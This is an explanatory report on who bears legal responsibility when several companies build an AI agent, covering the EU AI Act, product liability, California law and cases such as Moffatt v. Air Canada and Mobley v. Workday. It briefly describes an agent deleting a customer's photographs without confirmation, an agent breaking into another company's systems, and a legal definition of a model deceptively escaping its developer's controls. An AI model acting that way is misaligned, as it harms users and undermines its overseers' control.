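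The remedies also differ, because Ryan's proposal to remove personal data from every bid request has no simple equivalent in an AI supply chain. A ban on sending health information to hotels would have protected this customer but could endanger a guest who needs oxygen at night and wants the staff to know. The travel company can ask each guest what to pass on, but A supplies the same model to an insurer and a cruise line and can't make that choice for all of them.

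## Which duties does AI law give each company?

The EU's AI Act assigns roles before anything goes wrong, using facts such as whose name is on a product and who uses it. Those are simpler to establish than how far each company influenced the hotel note, which an investigator would have to work out to explain it. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, gives the definitions. A provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name, even free of charge. A deployer uses an AI system in its work. A company can be both at once.

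The heaviest duties concern high-risk systems, which include systems for purposes listed in the Act, such as choosing job applicants, and safety components of regulated products such as lifts. Before selling a hiring system, its provider must assess its risks, document how it works and show that it meets the Act's requirements. An employer that uses the system is a deployer, with lighter duties under Article 26. It must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent staff to oversee the system, check the quality of the data it enters, monitor the system, keep its logs, and stop using it if there is reason to think the system poses a risk. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* points out that most of these are duties of care. The employer must have a process for monitoring the system, for example, but doesn't have to guarantee that the process will prevent harm.

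### How a company becomes the provider

A company can become the provider of a system it did not build. Under the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, this happens when the company puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. A modification is substantial if the original provider's assessment did not foresee it and it affects the system's compliance or its purpose.

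Suppose Company C sells its travel model as a finished chat system, and the travel company starts using it to rank applicants for tour guide jobs. The travel company is now the provider of a high-risk system. C must give the travel company technical documentation, tell it about known limitations and failures, and let it test the system. But C can avoid these duties by clearly specifying in advance that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one. One sentence in its terms might be enough, and most suppliers have good reason to include it.

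A second rule requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with the companies that supply its models, tools, services or components. The agreement must set out the information, access and help the provider needs to comply. For a high-risk version of the booking assistant, this rule would cover D's orchestrator and E's payment tool as well as C's model. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the law so that breaching either duty can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

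The travel company has no contract with A, whose model is inside C's, and it is unclear whether the company would also need an agreement with A. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, reported in June that the AI Office, the Commission department that oversees the Act, was still preparing guidelines on responsibilities along the chain.

### What model makers must disclose

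The makers of general-purpose AI models have their own duties, whatever their customers build. Under Article 53, A must give companies that build AI systems on its model enough information to understand what the model can and can't do. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this includes the model's intended tasks, its acceptable uses, the technical requirements for integrating it, and the type and origin of its training data. A must also keep fuller records for the AI Office, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training content.

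If the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, A must also test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), or individual calculations. Below that level, a company that releases its model under a free, open-source licence need not give builders documentation, but it still needs the copyright policy and the training summary.

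These disclosures are general. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* gives the example of a bank that would learn about known biases in the training data but not how the risks differ between its uses of the model in Frankfurt and London. The model's maker probably could not tell the bank about those differences. Similarly, A could warn that its model tends to write full summaries, but it would not know that one of those summaries was going to a hotel.

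A non-EU company that doesn't want these duties can state clearly that its model is not for the EU market. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), another company that then builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU becomes the model's provider. This second company would have to document training that it did not carry out and may know almost nothing about.

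### When does adapting a model create new duties?

C trained A's model further on travel conversations. The Act does not specify when a company that does this becomes a provider of the resulting model. Under the Commission's guidelines, it becomes one if its modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

A common estimate of this computing power multiplies six by the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) and by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text. Suppose A's model has 200 billion parameters and A trained it on 15 trillion tokens:

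6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The threshold is a third of that, or 6 × 10^24. C used two million conversations of about 1,000 tokens each, two billion tokens in all:

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^9) = 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP

C is therefore below the threshold by a factor of 2,500. To reach it, C would need five trillion tokens of travel conversations.

If A keeps its figure secret and C can't estimate it, the guidelines replace it with a fixed number. The threshold becomes a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24, for a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 for other general-purpose models. Oddly, a company that used 4 × 10^24 FLOP to adapt A's model would become a provider if A kept its figure secret, but not if A disclosed it.

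A company that crosses the threshold must document only its own changes and the data it added. But if the original model had systemic risk, the company must also meet all the duties for such models, because the Commission thinks the first provider can't reasonably foresee what such a large modification will do.

The threshold is easy to apply and spares thousands of small companies from paperwork about models they barely altered. But the computing power used to modify a model is a poor measure of how much its behaviour has changed. A short round of training can teach a model to answer requests it used to refuse, or to pass on medical details it used to leave out. The European Commission calls the threshold an imperfect, forward-looking indicator and says that few modifications may meet it at present. A test that also covered new risks created by the changes would catch more of the cases that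 matter, though companies would find it harder to know in advance whether they met it.

If C sent its conversations to a training service and never held the model's weights (the values of its parameters), the guidelines suggest that whoever controls the weights, rather than C, may count as the modifier.

### The booking assistant, company by company

A travel booking assistant is not on the list of high-risk uses. The rules on written agreements and the duties in Article 26 therefore do not apply to it, which leaves rather little:

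| Company | Probable role under the AI Act | Main duties in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A | Provider of a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk | Inform companies that build on the model; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents |
| B | None, because hosting a model does not make it the provider | None |
| C | Not a model provider; provider of an AI system if it sells a finished one | If it is a system's provider, make sure people know they are dealing with AI and mark generated content |
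| D | Provider of an AI system if it sells the orchestrator or assistant as one | The same as C |
| E | None, if its payment tool contains no AI | None |
| Travel company | Deployer; also the provider if it had the assistant built and offers it under its own name | Support its staff's understanding of AI; as provider, the same as C |

The company whose name is on the assistant must therefore tell the customer that she is talking to a machine. Nothing in the table required anyone to check what the machine would send to the hotel. For several tasks that would have helped her, the AI Act names no one:

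| Task | Who must do it in December 2026 | Who would have to do it if the high-risk rules applied |
|---|---|---|
| Explain how C's training changed the model | No one | C, under a written agreement |
| Test the assembled assistant before launch | No one | The assistant's provider |
| Keep logs of each step | No one | The provider and the deployer |
| Agree how to mark repeated payment requests | No one | Possibly D and E, under their written agreements |
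| Report the hotel note to an authority | Possibly A, if it ever hears of it | The assistant's provider, if the note counts as a serious incident |

The first gap matters most for a chain of companies. A's documentation describes the model before C changed it, and C is so far below the threshold that it doesn't have to document the change. The travel company could ask C for this information in a contract, but a small customer can't easily make a supplier agree.

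Other laws fill part of the gap. The GDPR requires the travel company to keep customers' data secure and to send the hotel only the data it needs, and payment law covers the second charge. But if the same companies had built a hiring tool, the AI Act would have required its provider to examine the whole system, including the parts it bought. The Act requires one company to check how the parts of a high-risk product work together, whereas no company in an ad auction has to do this.

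### What applies in December 2026

That provider would not have to do so yet. The EU delayed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a separate law from the proposed changes to the GDPR, sets these dates:

| Rule | Date of application |
|---|---|
| Bans on certain uses of AI | 2 February 2025; new bans on AI systems that make intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material, 2 December 2026 |
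| Duties of general-purpose model providers | 2 August 2025; for models already on the market by then, 2 August 2027 |
| The Commission's power to fine model providers | 2 August 2026 |
| Telling people that they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 |
| Marking AI-generated content | 2 August 2026; for systems already on the market by then, 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk systems for listed uses, such as hiring | 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026 |
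| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2028, instead of 2 August 2027 |

Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) includes chatbot responses among the content companies must be able to mark. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, has warned its members that the delay for high-risk systems is not a general reprieve.

Many high-risk systems will stay outside the rules even after the new dates. If a company sells a hiring tool before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling the same tool unless it significantly changes the design. Only systems meant for public authorities have a final deadline, in August 2030. It is unclear how this will work when A can replace the model under a hiring tool overnight, because the tool may then rank applicants differently even if its own provider has changed nothing.

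### Who enforces the Act?

Only the Commission, through the AI Office, can enforce the duties of model providers. Since August it has been able to fine them up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. National authorities supervise most AI systems, but the Digital Omnibus moved to the AI Office those that come from the same company or corporate group as their model and those that form part of very large online platforms or search engines.

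If A had built the whole booking assistant, the AI Office would supervise all of it. Because several companies built it, the Commission supervises A's model, a national authority supervises the assistant, and a data protection authority deals with the hotel note. The Act therefore splits supervision when the evidence is most scattered. A national authority can ask the AI Office to request information from A on its behalf, but someone must first suspect that A's model is part of the problem.

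For systems under its direct control, the AI Office can inspect premises, copy data, order a company to explain its system and preserve records, and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. If a national authority asks it to act against such a system, the AI Office must answer within four months and give reasons if it declines. The new deadline would not have forced a decision on Ryan's complaint about Google, which the Irish regulator has left undecided for more than eight years. It only requires the AI Office to say whether it will act, and only authorities have a right to that answer.

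On 12 October 2026 the Commission published draft procedural rules for these cases, which it plans to adopt before the end of the year. The rules would apply to the AI systems it supervises directly, not to fines on A as the provider of a model. The AI Office has five years to impose a fine. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) reports that each of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years. This would prevent a company from escaping a fine by drawing out an investigation, but it would also give the investigator less reason to hurry. Companies under investigation could see the evidence against them only through outside advisers, to protect other firms' business secrets.

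### Assigned roles and actual influence

Several companies can be controllers at once under the GDPR's influence test, whereas the AI Act passes the provider's role from one company to the next. If the travel company turns C's system into a hiring tool, the travel company replaces C as the provider of that tool. A company that sells another's high-risk system under its own name can agree by contract that the original provider will keep the provider's duties.

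Assigning roles in advance greatly reduces the need for investigation. A rejected job applicant's lawyer can look for the provider's name on the product, and a regulator can immediately ask that company for its risk assessment. Companies can also budget for duties they know about. IAB Europe, by contrast, waited years for the courts to settle its role in the TCF.

The drawback is that a company can influence a system without having a matching duty under the Act. IAB Europe's counterpart in AI might be a body that publishes a protocol for agents and expels companies that misuse it. Even if everyone has to follow its rules, such a body has no role under the Act unless it also supplies an AI system or a component. Similarly, C wrote standing instructions that may have caused the hotel note, but the roles in the Act don't depend on who wrote them. The two laws apply together, so a data protection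 authority could still examine C's influence over the customer's data, but not over the double charge, which is mainly about money.

### Should sector regulators supervise the suppliers?

In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Chris Reed, a law professor at Queen Mary University of London, and five student researchers argue for going further. They call the company that adapts a model the "deployer" and the business that uses the adapted model the "user", so their "user" is the AI Act's "deployer".

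Most regulation, they argue, assumes that a regulated firm knows what risks it creates and can control them. A bank that uses an AI agent may lack both the knowledge and the control, because its suppliers hold much of each and keep what they know confidential. But financial regulation still places the whole risk on the bank. The bank may even have a reason not to monitor the agent closely, because doing so produces evidence that its regulator can use against it.

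Reed and colleagues propose extending regulators' reach to the suppliers of the firms they regulate. A regulator could start with the contracts between them. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority already requires firms that outsource their computing to secure the supplier's cooperation and access to its data and premises, and suppliers responded by offering special terms for financial firms. The authority could similarly publish a list of what banks should ask their AI suppliers. Suppliers wouldn't have to answer, but they would find it harder to justify refusing.

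A regulator could also supervise some suppliers directly. Since 2025 the British Treasury has been able to designate a company as a "critical third party" if its failure could threaten the financial system's stability. A designated company must assess itself every year and take part in tests and incident exercises. The researchers expected Britain to designate major AI providers by the end of 2026.

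One objection is that this spreads responsibility too thinly. If a bank, an integrator and a developer all answer to the regulator for the same loan decision, each can say that another was better placed to prevent the mistake. Advocate General Bobek had the same worry about joint controllers. The paper's answer is that the bank should remain primarily responsible and that the suppliers' duties would be added to the bank's own. That answers the objection only if the duties differ, for example if the developer must disclose known failures and the bank must test its own use of the model. If the rule only requires both to "manage risk", they can still easily blame each other.

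The researchers also acknowledge practical problems. Regulators may lack the expertise to combine what many companies tell them. Governments may object when another country regulates their firms, and a developer that sells to banks, hospitals and broadcasters in thirty countries could face many contradictory rules. The researchers suggest that the large AI providers could do some of the analysis instead, because they employ people with the necessary skills. Microsoft, which funded the research, is among the companies that would gain influence from this suggestion, though it would also face the added supervision.

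The British scheme would do less for individual customers than the argument for it implies. It aims to prevent disruption to the financial system, such as a cloud failure that stops payments at ten banks, so one wrongly refused loan would not trigger it. It also depends on a sector having a strong regulator with a list of authorised firms. E probably has such a regulator because it handles payments, but many businesses that use AI, including much of the travel trade, have no close equivalent.

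### Incident reports in California

The United States has no federal statute comparable to the AI Act, and the main state laws on advanced AI focus on developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the threshold at which the EU presumes systemic risk. A developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million can face a penalty of up to $1 million for failing to report. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, sets a 72-hour limit for similar reports.

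SB 53 defines these incidents narrowly. They include cases where loss of control over a model causes death or injury, where a catastrophic risk results in harm, and where a model uses deception to escape its developer's controls in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. An agent that breaks into another company's systems, as happened at Hugging Face in July 2026, might not qualify if nobody was hurt.

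A's model, at 1.8 × 10^25 operations, is too small for SB 53 to cover. Even for a larger model, the duty would begin only when the developer discovered the incident. C, D and the travel company would probably notice a problem first, because they see the complaints, but the law doesn't require any of them to tell the developer.

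## Who pays when several companies contributed to a harm?

If the customer whose card the booking assistant charged twice sued for negligence to recover her €400, she would have to show that a company failed to take reasonable care. That would be difficult if Company D's orchestrator sent the same request twice and Company E's payment tool processed the repeat as a new purchase. A change to either tool would have prevented the second charge, but both worked as such software normally does, so a court might not find either company careless.

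This is the problem of many hands, which the political theorist Dennis Thompson named in a 1980 article on the moral responsibility of public officials. He argued that officials answer individually for what they contribute knowingly and freely, and rejected blaming either whoever is in charge or the organisation as a whole. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). She also described other obstacles to accountability, including that people blame the computer and that software companies claim ownership of their programs while disclaiming liability for them.

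A contribution can also seem too small to count as the cause. Courts usually ask whether the harm would have happened without the contribution. Suppose Company C's instructions and the travel company's were each enough to put the customer's diagnosis in the note to the hotel. Each company could argue that removing its own instructions would have changed nothing. Many legal systems make exceptions for such cases, but the customer would first have to learn that both sets of instructions existed.

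In *Locating Fault for AI Harms* (2025), the legal scholars Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor look for fault in the system as a whole. They draw on safety engineering, which treats many accidents as failures to control how parts interact, even when no single part is broken. On this view, D should have found out how E's tool handles repeated requests, and E should have expected some of its customers to forget to mark them. The double charge is easy to foresee once someone considers the two tools together. This approach works better against D, which chose E's tool, than against Company A, which trained the underlying model and may not know that the assistant exists. The customer who was charged twice would still need evidence of how the companies worked together, and the companies hold most of it.

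### Liability without fault

Nissenbaum proposed strict liability, meaning liability without proof of carelessness, for defective software sold to consumers. Thirty years later, the EU is adopting something close to it. Its *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, covers products that companies place on the EU market after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the previous rules unless a substantial modification or update brings them under the new ones, according to the product law blog Product Law Perspective (2026).

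Software now counts as a product, whether it runs on a customer's phone or in the cloud, but information such as the text of an e-book does not. The manufacturer may be the company that developed the software, had it made, or put its own name on it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. A court must consider how people will foreseeably use it, whether it can learn after its release, and how other products may affect it. A company can't make a defective product safe merely by listing everything that might go wrong.

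The manufacturer of the finished product is liable for damage from defective components that it built in or allowed others to connect, and so is the maker of the defective component. The travel company, whose name is on the assistant, would therefore be the easiest to sue, even though it wrote almost none of the software.

Two common defences would do little to help the travel company, even if A changed its model overnight and made the assistant dangerous. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the product's release, but not if the defect came from software updates within its control. Those include updates it has agreed to accept from another company, so the travel company's contract with C might be enough to put A's change within its control. Saying that it couldn't see beyond C wouldn't help the travel company either. The defence for defects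 that nobody could have discovered depends on the most advanced knowledge available to anyone, whatever the company itself knew.

### A claim for lost photographs

The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. The double charge and the hotel note fit none of these categories, so neither could support a claim under the directive.

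Suppose the travel company launches a new assistant in January 2027 that can save booking documents in a customer's online storage and delete outdated ones. C's model misclassifies a folder of family photographs as old travel files, and D's orchestrator deletes it without the customer's confirmation. She has no backup, and a recovery firm charges her €6,000 to restore the photographs. If she could have downloaded them again for free, she would have had no financial loss to claim.

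She sues the travel company. Her storage account shows that the folder disappeared during her conversation with the assistant, which is probably enough to make her claim plausible. The court can then order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and to compile documents and present them in a form she can understand. The order must be proportionate and take account of trade secrets. If the company doesn't comply, the court must presume that the assistant was defective.

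She may not need that presumption, because the court must also presume a defect if she shows that an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage. An assistant that erases photographs while filing a hotel booking seems to be such a malfunction. The court will then presume that the defect caused the loss if such defects typically cause that kind of loss. If the technology still makes proof excessively difficult, she only has to show that a defect, or the causal link, is likely, and she does not have to explain how the AI works. The company can try to rebut each presumption.

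These disclosure rules apply to the parties to the case. National law decides whether she can get evidence from anyone else, so if she sues only the travel company, she may not see C's tests or D's records. She could sue all three companies, but to win against C or D she would have to show that the component that company supplied was defective. The travel company is liable whichever component failed, so suing it is less risky.

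If all three are liable, she can collect the full €6,000 from any of them, as she could from joint controllers under the GDPR. The company that pays can then claim contributions from the others under national law. Suppose a court assigns 20% of the responsibility to the travel company, 30% to C and 50% to D. If the customer collects from the travel company, the bill might end up like this:

| Situation | Travel company | C | D |
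|---|---|---|---|
| All three can pay | €1,200 | €1,800 | €3,000 |
| The travel company has waived its claim against D | €4,200 | €1,800 | €0 |
| C is insolvent | €3,000 | €0 | €3,000 |
| C is insolvent and the travel company has waived its claim against D | €6,000 | €0 | €0 |

Some countries would divide an insolvent company's share among the others, which would change the third row.

If D is a small software maker with fewer than 50 employees and meets a financial limit, it can ask the travel company to waive in advance its right to recover any money from D. EU lawmakers intended this waiver to support innovation, and reasoned that the victim can always claim from the manufacturer of the whole product.

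But the waiver does not affect the customer. If she sues D first, D must pay her the full €6,000 and can then seek €1,200 from the travel company and €1,800 from C. Whether D saves or loses €3,000 therefore depends on whom the customer sues, unless D's contract also obliges the travel company to reimburse it. It is less clear whether a large supplier such as A could rely on a similar waiver, because the directive expressly protects only small suppliers and otherwise refers to national law.

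### Losses outside the directive

Financial loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination do not by themselves create liability under the directive. The customer would have to recover the second €400 through her contract or payment law, and seek compensation for the hotel note under the GDPR. If a hiring system unfairly rejected a job applicant, the applicant would have to rely on equality law. If the assistant had erased a freelance photographer's work instead of family pictures, the directive would not cover that loss either.

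In September 2022, the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims that depend on fault. If a company broke a relevant duty of care, the directive would have let courts presume that the breach led to the AI system's harmful output. It would also have let them order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

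Critics had said that the proposal overlapped with the Product Liability Directive. That was partly true for physical injuries, but much less so for a rejected job applicant, who can't use that directive. The withdrawn proposal would have made her case easier, though she would still have had to show that a company was at fault. The EU's strongest liability rules cover accidents that destroy things, whereas a system that books travel or ranks job applicants is more likely to make people lose money, privacy or opportunities.

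### Blaming the machine

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt booked a flight with Air Canada after a grandmother's death. A chatbot on the airline's website had suggested that Moffatt could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after booking. Staff later said the airline did not allow this, according to *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. Law360 Canada's *Court rejects Air Canada’s ‘remarkable’ denial of liability* reports that Moffatt claimed $880.

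The tribunal understood the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It rejected this argument, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees. Moffatt did not have to find out who had built the chatbot. The case shows how a customer can avoid the problem of many hands by suing the company whose website gave the wrong answer. However, the tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts, and it did not consider whether a supplier should share the cost.

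California has since barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The ban, which the state added through AB 316 as Civil Code section 1714.46, has been in force since January 2026. The law firm Baker Botts calls it narrow but targeted. In a Californian version of the booking case, it would apply to A, C, D and the travel company.

They could still dispute that their conduct caused the harm or that they could have foreseen it. According to a summary by AGORA, a database of AI laws, defendants can also present evidence of other parties' fault. So D could no longer blame the agent, but it could still blame E. Dividing the fault can reduce what a victim receives. Under a California rule from 1986, each defendant who shares the fault for an injury is liable for all of the victim's economic losses, but only for its own share of losses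 such as pain. In a negligence case with $10,000 of medical bills and $10,000 for pain, a company that was 20% at fault would have to pay at most $12,000. The victim would have to pursue the other companies for the remaining $8,000.

Companies may argue about foreseeability more often now that agents can do things nobody planned. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue in *Law at the Speed of AI* that courts require only the general kind of harm to be foreseeable, and that an agent's unpredictability is part of the risk a company takes by using it. This seems sound for the photographs, because anyone who gives an agent permission to delete files can foresee that it might delete the wrong ones. It is harder to apply to A, which gave no such permission. The paper describes strict liability for whoever runs an agent, or for the orchestrator of a group of agents, as an open question. It also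 warns that companies may be unable to insure against strict liability without better ways to trace what agents did. Blycha, Myint and colleagues are promoting their own registry system, which is meant to provide that tracing.

### Suing the vendor

It is harder to say whether someone can sue a software supplier over decisions that its customers say they made themselves. Derek Mobley sued Workday, an American company whose software employers use to handle job applications, after more than a hundred unsuccessful applications. He alleges that Workday's screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability. Workday replied that federal discrimination law applies to employers and that it was not his employer.

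In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case continue on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent, meaning that it acted on their behalf. According to Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*, she found it plausible that employers had delegated to Workday their traditional job of rejecting or advancing candidates. Maynard Nexsen's *Emerging Liability for AI-Driven Hiring Tools* explains that an employer's agent can itself count as an employer under the federal laws in the case.

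Judge Lin took a similar approach to California law in June 2026. Workday had argued that its liability as an agent must depend on its customers' liability. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that she disagreed because California law makes an agent directly liable for its own part in regulated hiring activities. Applicants may therefore be able to sue Workday without first proving a case against every employer. The ruling also lets applicants outside California sue under the state's law, because they allege that Workday designed and ran the tools from its headquarters there.

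Evidence has been harder to get. On 1 June 2026, a judge ruled that Workday did not have to hand over data from its bias tests because attorney-client privilege protected it, according to Law360's timeline of the case, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. The ruling gives companies a reason to run such tests through their lawyers. EU disclosure rules also protect legally privileged information, so a European claimant could face the same obstacle.

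The latest dispute is over whether applicants can sue as a group. More than 15,000 people have joined the age discrimination claim since the court gave it preliminary approval in May 2025. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the court to break up that group and refuse wider classes, which it said could include millions of applicants, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The hearing is due on 9 March 2027.

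Workday calls itself a software vendor that made none of the decisions. It says that two companies built the three tools in dispute and trained them on different data, and that each employer chooses whether to enable them and how to configure them. A court would therefore have to examine its role job by job. Workday also says there is no evidence that its AI scored or screened the overwhelming majority of the people who joined the age claim. It adds that applicants reported the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had enabled one of the tools as from nearly 500 that had not.

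The comparison would seriously weaken the applicants' case if it were sound, but it comes from their written statements and does not measure rejection rates. People can be rejected by both kinds of employer and still be more likely to be rejected by one of them. The argument about configuration is stronger, since a tool may affect applicants differently at different companies. But if the court accepts that argument, applicants will have to bring their claims separately, and few will be able to afford experts to examine the software. No court has yet decided whether the tools discriminated against anyone.

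### Dividing the bill

Neither the Product Liability Directive nor California's ban on blaming AI includes a formula for dividing the cost among companies. Courts and scholars have suggested several principles, which lead to different results for the photographs:

| Principle | Who would probably pay most | How a contract can get in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Control: whoever directed the harmful act pays | D, whose software deleted the folder | D's terms may call the travel company responsible for every action |
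| Knowledge: whoever knew of the danger pays | C, if its tests had shown the model misreading folders | A general warning lets C argue that the travel company also knew |
| Profit: whoever gains from the activity pays | The travel company, if it earns the most from each booking | A powerful supplier can keep its income and pass on the risk |
| Cheapest avoider: whoever could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost pays | D, which could have added a request for confirmation | The company that has to pay may be unable to make the repair |

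Actual knowledge is a risky basis for liability because a company can protect itself by not running tests. Courts can avoid this by asking what the company should have known. Profit is a good reason to make the travel company compensate the customer first, but a company's income is weak evidence of whether it could have prevented the accident. Control is a better basis, provided courts look at who actually configured the software, as the CJEU does in data protection cases, and not at the roles assigned in the terms of service.

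The idea of the cheapest avoider comes from the legal scholar Guido Calabresi's *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). It is probably the best guide to dividing the cost of a harm, because it puts the cost where it is most likely to prevent another accident. Suppose ten customers a year lose photographs, at a total cost of €60,000. D could prevent this by spending €2,000 on a confirmation step. The travel company would need to spend €15,000 on extra testing, and C would need to spend €40,000 on retraining its model. If D had to pay for the losses, it would add the step.

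If contracts leave the losses with the travel company, it could in theory pay D €2,000 to make the change. But it would have to know that the orchestrator was the problem, and D would have to agree. Otherwise the travel company may spend €15,000 on testing, or keep paying for lost photographs. A court also needs to know what each precaution would have cost, and the companies have an interest in exaggerating their own figures.

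Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, point out that the disclaimers in model providers' standard terms can leave customers to bear the losses. A cap on liability can have a similar effect. If C charges the travel company €500 a month and limits its liability to a year's fees, it would pay at most €6,000 of its €18,000 share (30% of €60,000). The travel company would have to cover the other €12,000.

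The security company CrowdStrike relied on a cap of this kind after its faulty update grounded flights in July 2024. Delta Air Lines sought hundreds of millions of dollars, but CrowdStrike said their contract limited its liability to a few million. In May 2025 a judge in Georgia let Delta pursue a claim for gross negligence, which limits on liability often don't apply to. Few travel companies could afford a lawsuit like Delta's. The Product Liability Directive forbids companies from limiting by contract what they owe an injured person, but it doesn't generally stop large suppliers from limiting what they owe their business customers.

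People may also want remedies other than compensation. Hopkins and colleagues distinguish between recourse, which stops a harm; repair, which corrects it; reparation, which compensates for it; and prevention. Each must be technically, financially and legally possible, and either the companies involved must agree to it or someone must compel them.

They illustrate this with an invented hospital that uses one company's software to transcribe doctors' speech and another's to warn of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. An update makes the transcription less accurate for doctors with certain accents. The sepsis software then receives faulty records and misses high-risk patients. Its maker loses contracts, possibly without learning that another company's update was to blame.

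In the researchers' imagined case, a single firm that owned all the software could find and repair the fault more easily, but it would have little reason to admit the fault or pay compensation. If many firms competed, the hospital could switch to another sepsis product, but this would not help if the new one used the same transcripts. The researchers did not survey real companies, so their study can't show how often each outcome occurs.

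That distinction fits the case of the photographs. The travel company can switch off the storage feature and pay for the recovery, but only D can add the confirmation step to its orchestrator. If the travel company has waived its claim against D, D can keep selling the orchestrator unchanged to other companies until one of their customers sues D directly.

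## What changes when agents choose the other parties?

The travel company knew that C and D had supplied its assistant, and D had chosen E's payment tool before any customer used the assistant. An orchestrator can also pick tools and other companies' agents while it works on a request. The supply chain then exists for a single task, and the next customer may get a different one.

### A chain built for one customer

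Suppose a customer asks a newer version of the assistant for two nights in Lisbon and a ride from the airport, for less than €600. She mentions that she has epilepsy and would like a ground-floor room. D's orchestrator uses the language model to split the request into three tasks: finding a room, finding a ride and paying for both. It then looks for tools and agents that can do each one.

Shared protocols make this search possible. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, standardises how agents connect to tools and data sources. A tool's operator describes what the tool does and what input it needs, and the model picks a tool from these descriptions. The Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A), which Google introduced in 2025, lets agents give tasks to one another. An agent's operator publishes a "card" listing the agent's skills and address, so the orchestrator can delegate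 the airport ride to a company that D has never dealt with. That company's agent may pass part of the job to others before it returns a result. The orchestrator tries another supplier if one fails, then combines the results into an itinerary.

Two customers who make the same request might therefore get these chains:

| Task | Monday's customer | Tuesday's customer |
|---|---|---|
| Room | A hotel group's agent | A comparison site's agent, which asks a wholesaler |
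| Airport ride | A taxi firm's agent | A minibus company's agent, because the taxi firm's is slow to answer |
| Payment | E's tool | E's tool |

If the orchestrator could choose from 20 hotel agents, 10 transport agents and 3 payment tools, it could build 20 × 10 × 3 = 600 chains. A list of the 33 suppliers would fit on one page, but it wouldn't show which three had handled a particular booking, and it would leave out the wholesaler.

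The law often assumes there is time to approve a supplier. Under the GDPR, a processor needs the controller's written authorisation before it brings in another processor, such as a translation service. The authorisation can be general, but the processor must then tell the controller about new suppliers so that it can object. An orchestrator that picks a translation service in two seconds leaves no time for an objection. The AI Act requires written agreements for high-risk systems, which raises a similar problem unless suppliers' agents can accept standard terms automatically.

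When an agent chooses suppliers during the task, companies that don't get the business can still receive the customer's data, as losing bidders do in ad auctions. To compare prices, the orchestrator might send the customer's whole request to five hotel agents. Only one hotel gets the booking, but all five learn that she has epilepsy. D could prevent this by asking for a ground-floor room on certain dates and sending her name only to the hotel she books. Ryan proposed much the same for ad auctions in 2018, and it should be easier here, because a hotel doesn't need to know who she is to quote a price. D would be responsible for designing the search this way, since its software chooses who receives the request, as an ad exchange's does.

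Blycha and colleagues point out that current protocols can establish that an agent exists and had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly gave it the authority to act.

### What EU law expects of an agent's provider

The EU's AI Act has no separate category for agents. They fall under its general definition of an AI system, as Nannini, Smith and colleagues explain in *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026). The rules that apply depend on the agent's field of work, what it does to outside systems and whose rights it affects. An agent that answers customers and issues refunds mainly raises questions of transparency and data protection, while similar software that ranks job applicants is classed as high-risk.

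Nannini and colleagues review earlier legal scholarship, which found that agents strain the Act's assumption that each company has a fixed role. In the travel assistant example, D supplies the travel company with an orchestrator. If that orchestrator also accepts tasks from other firms' agents, D becomes a supplier to companies it may never have heard of.

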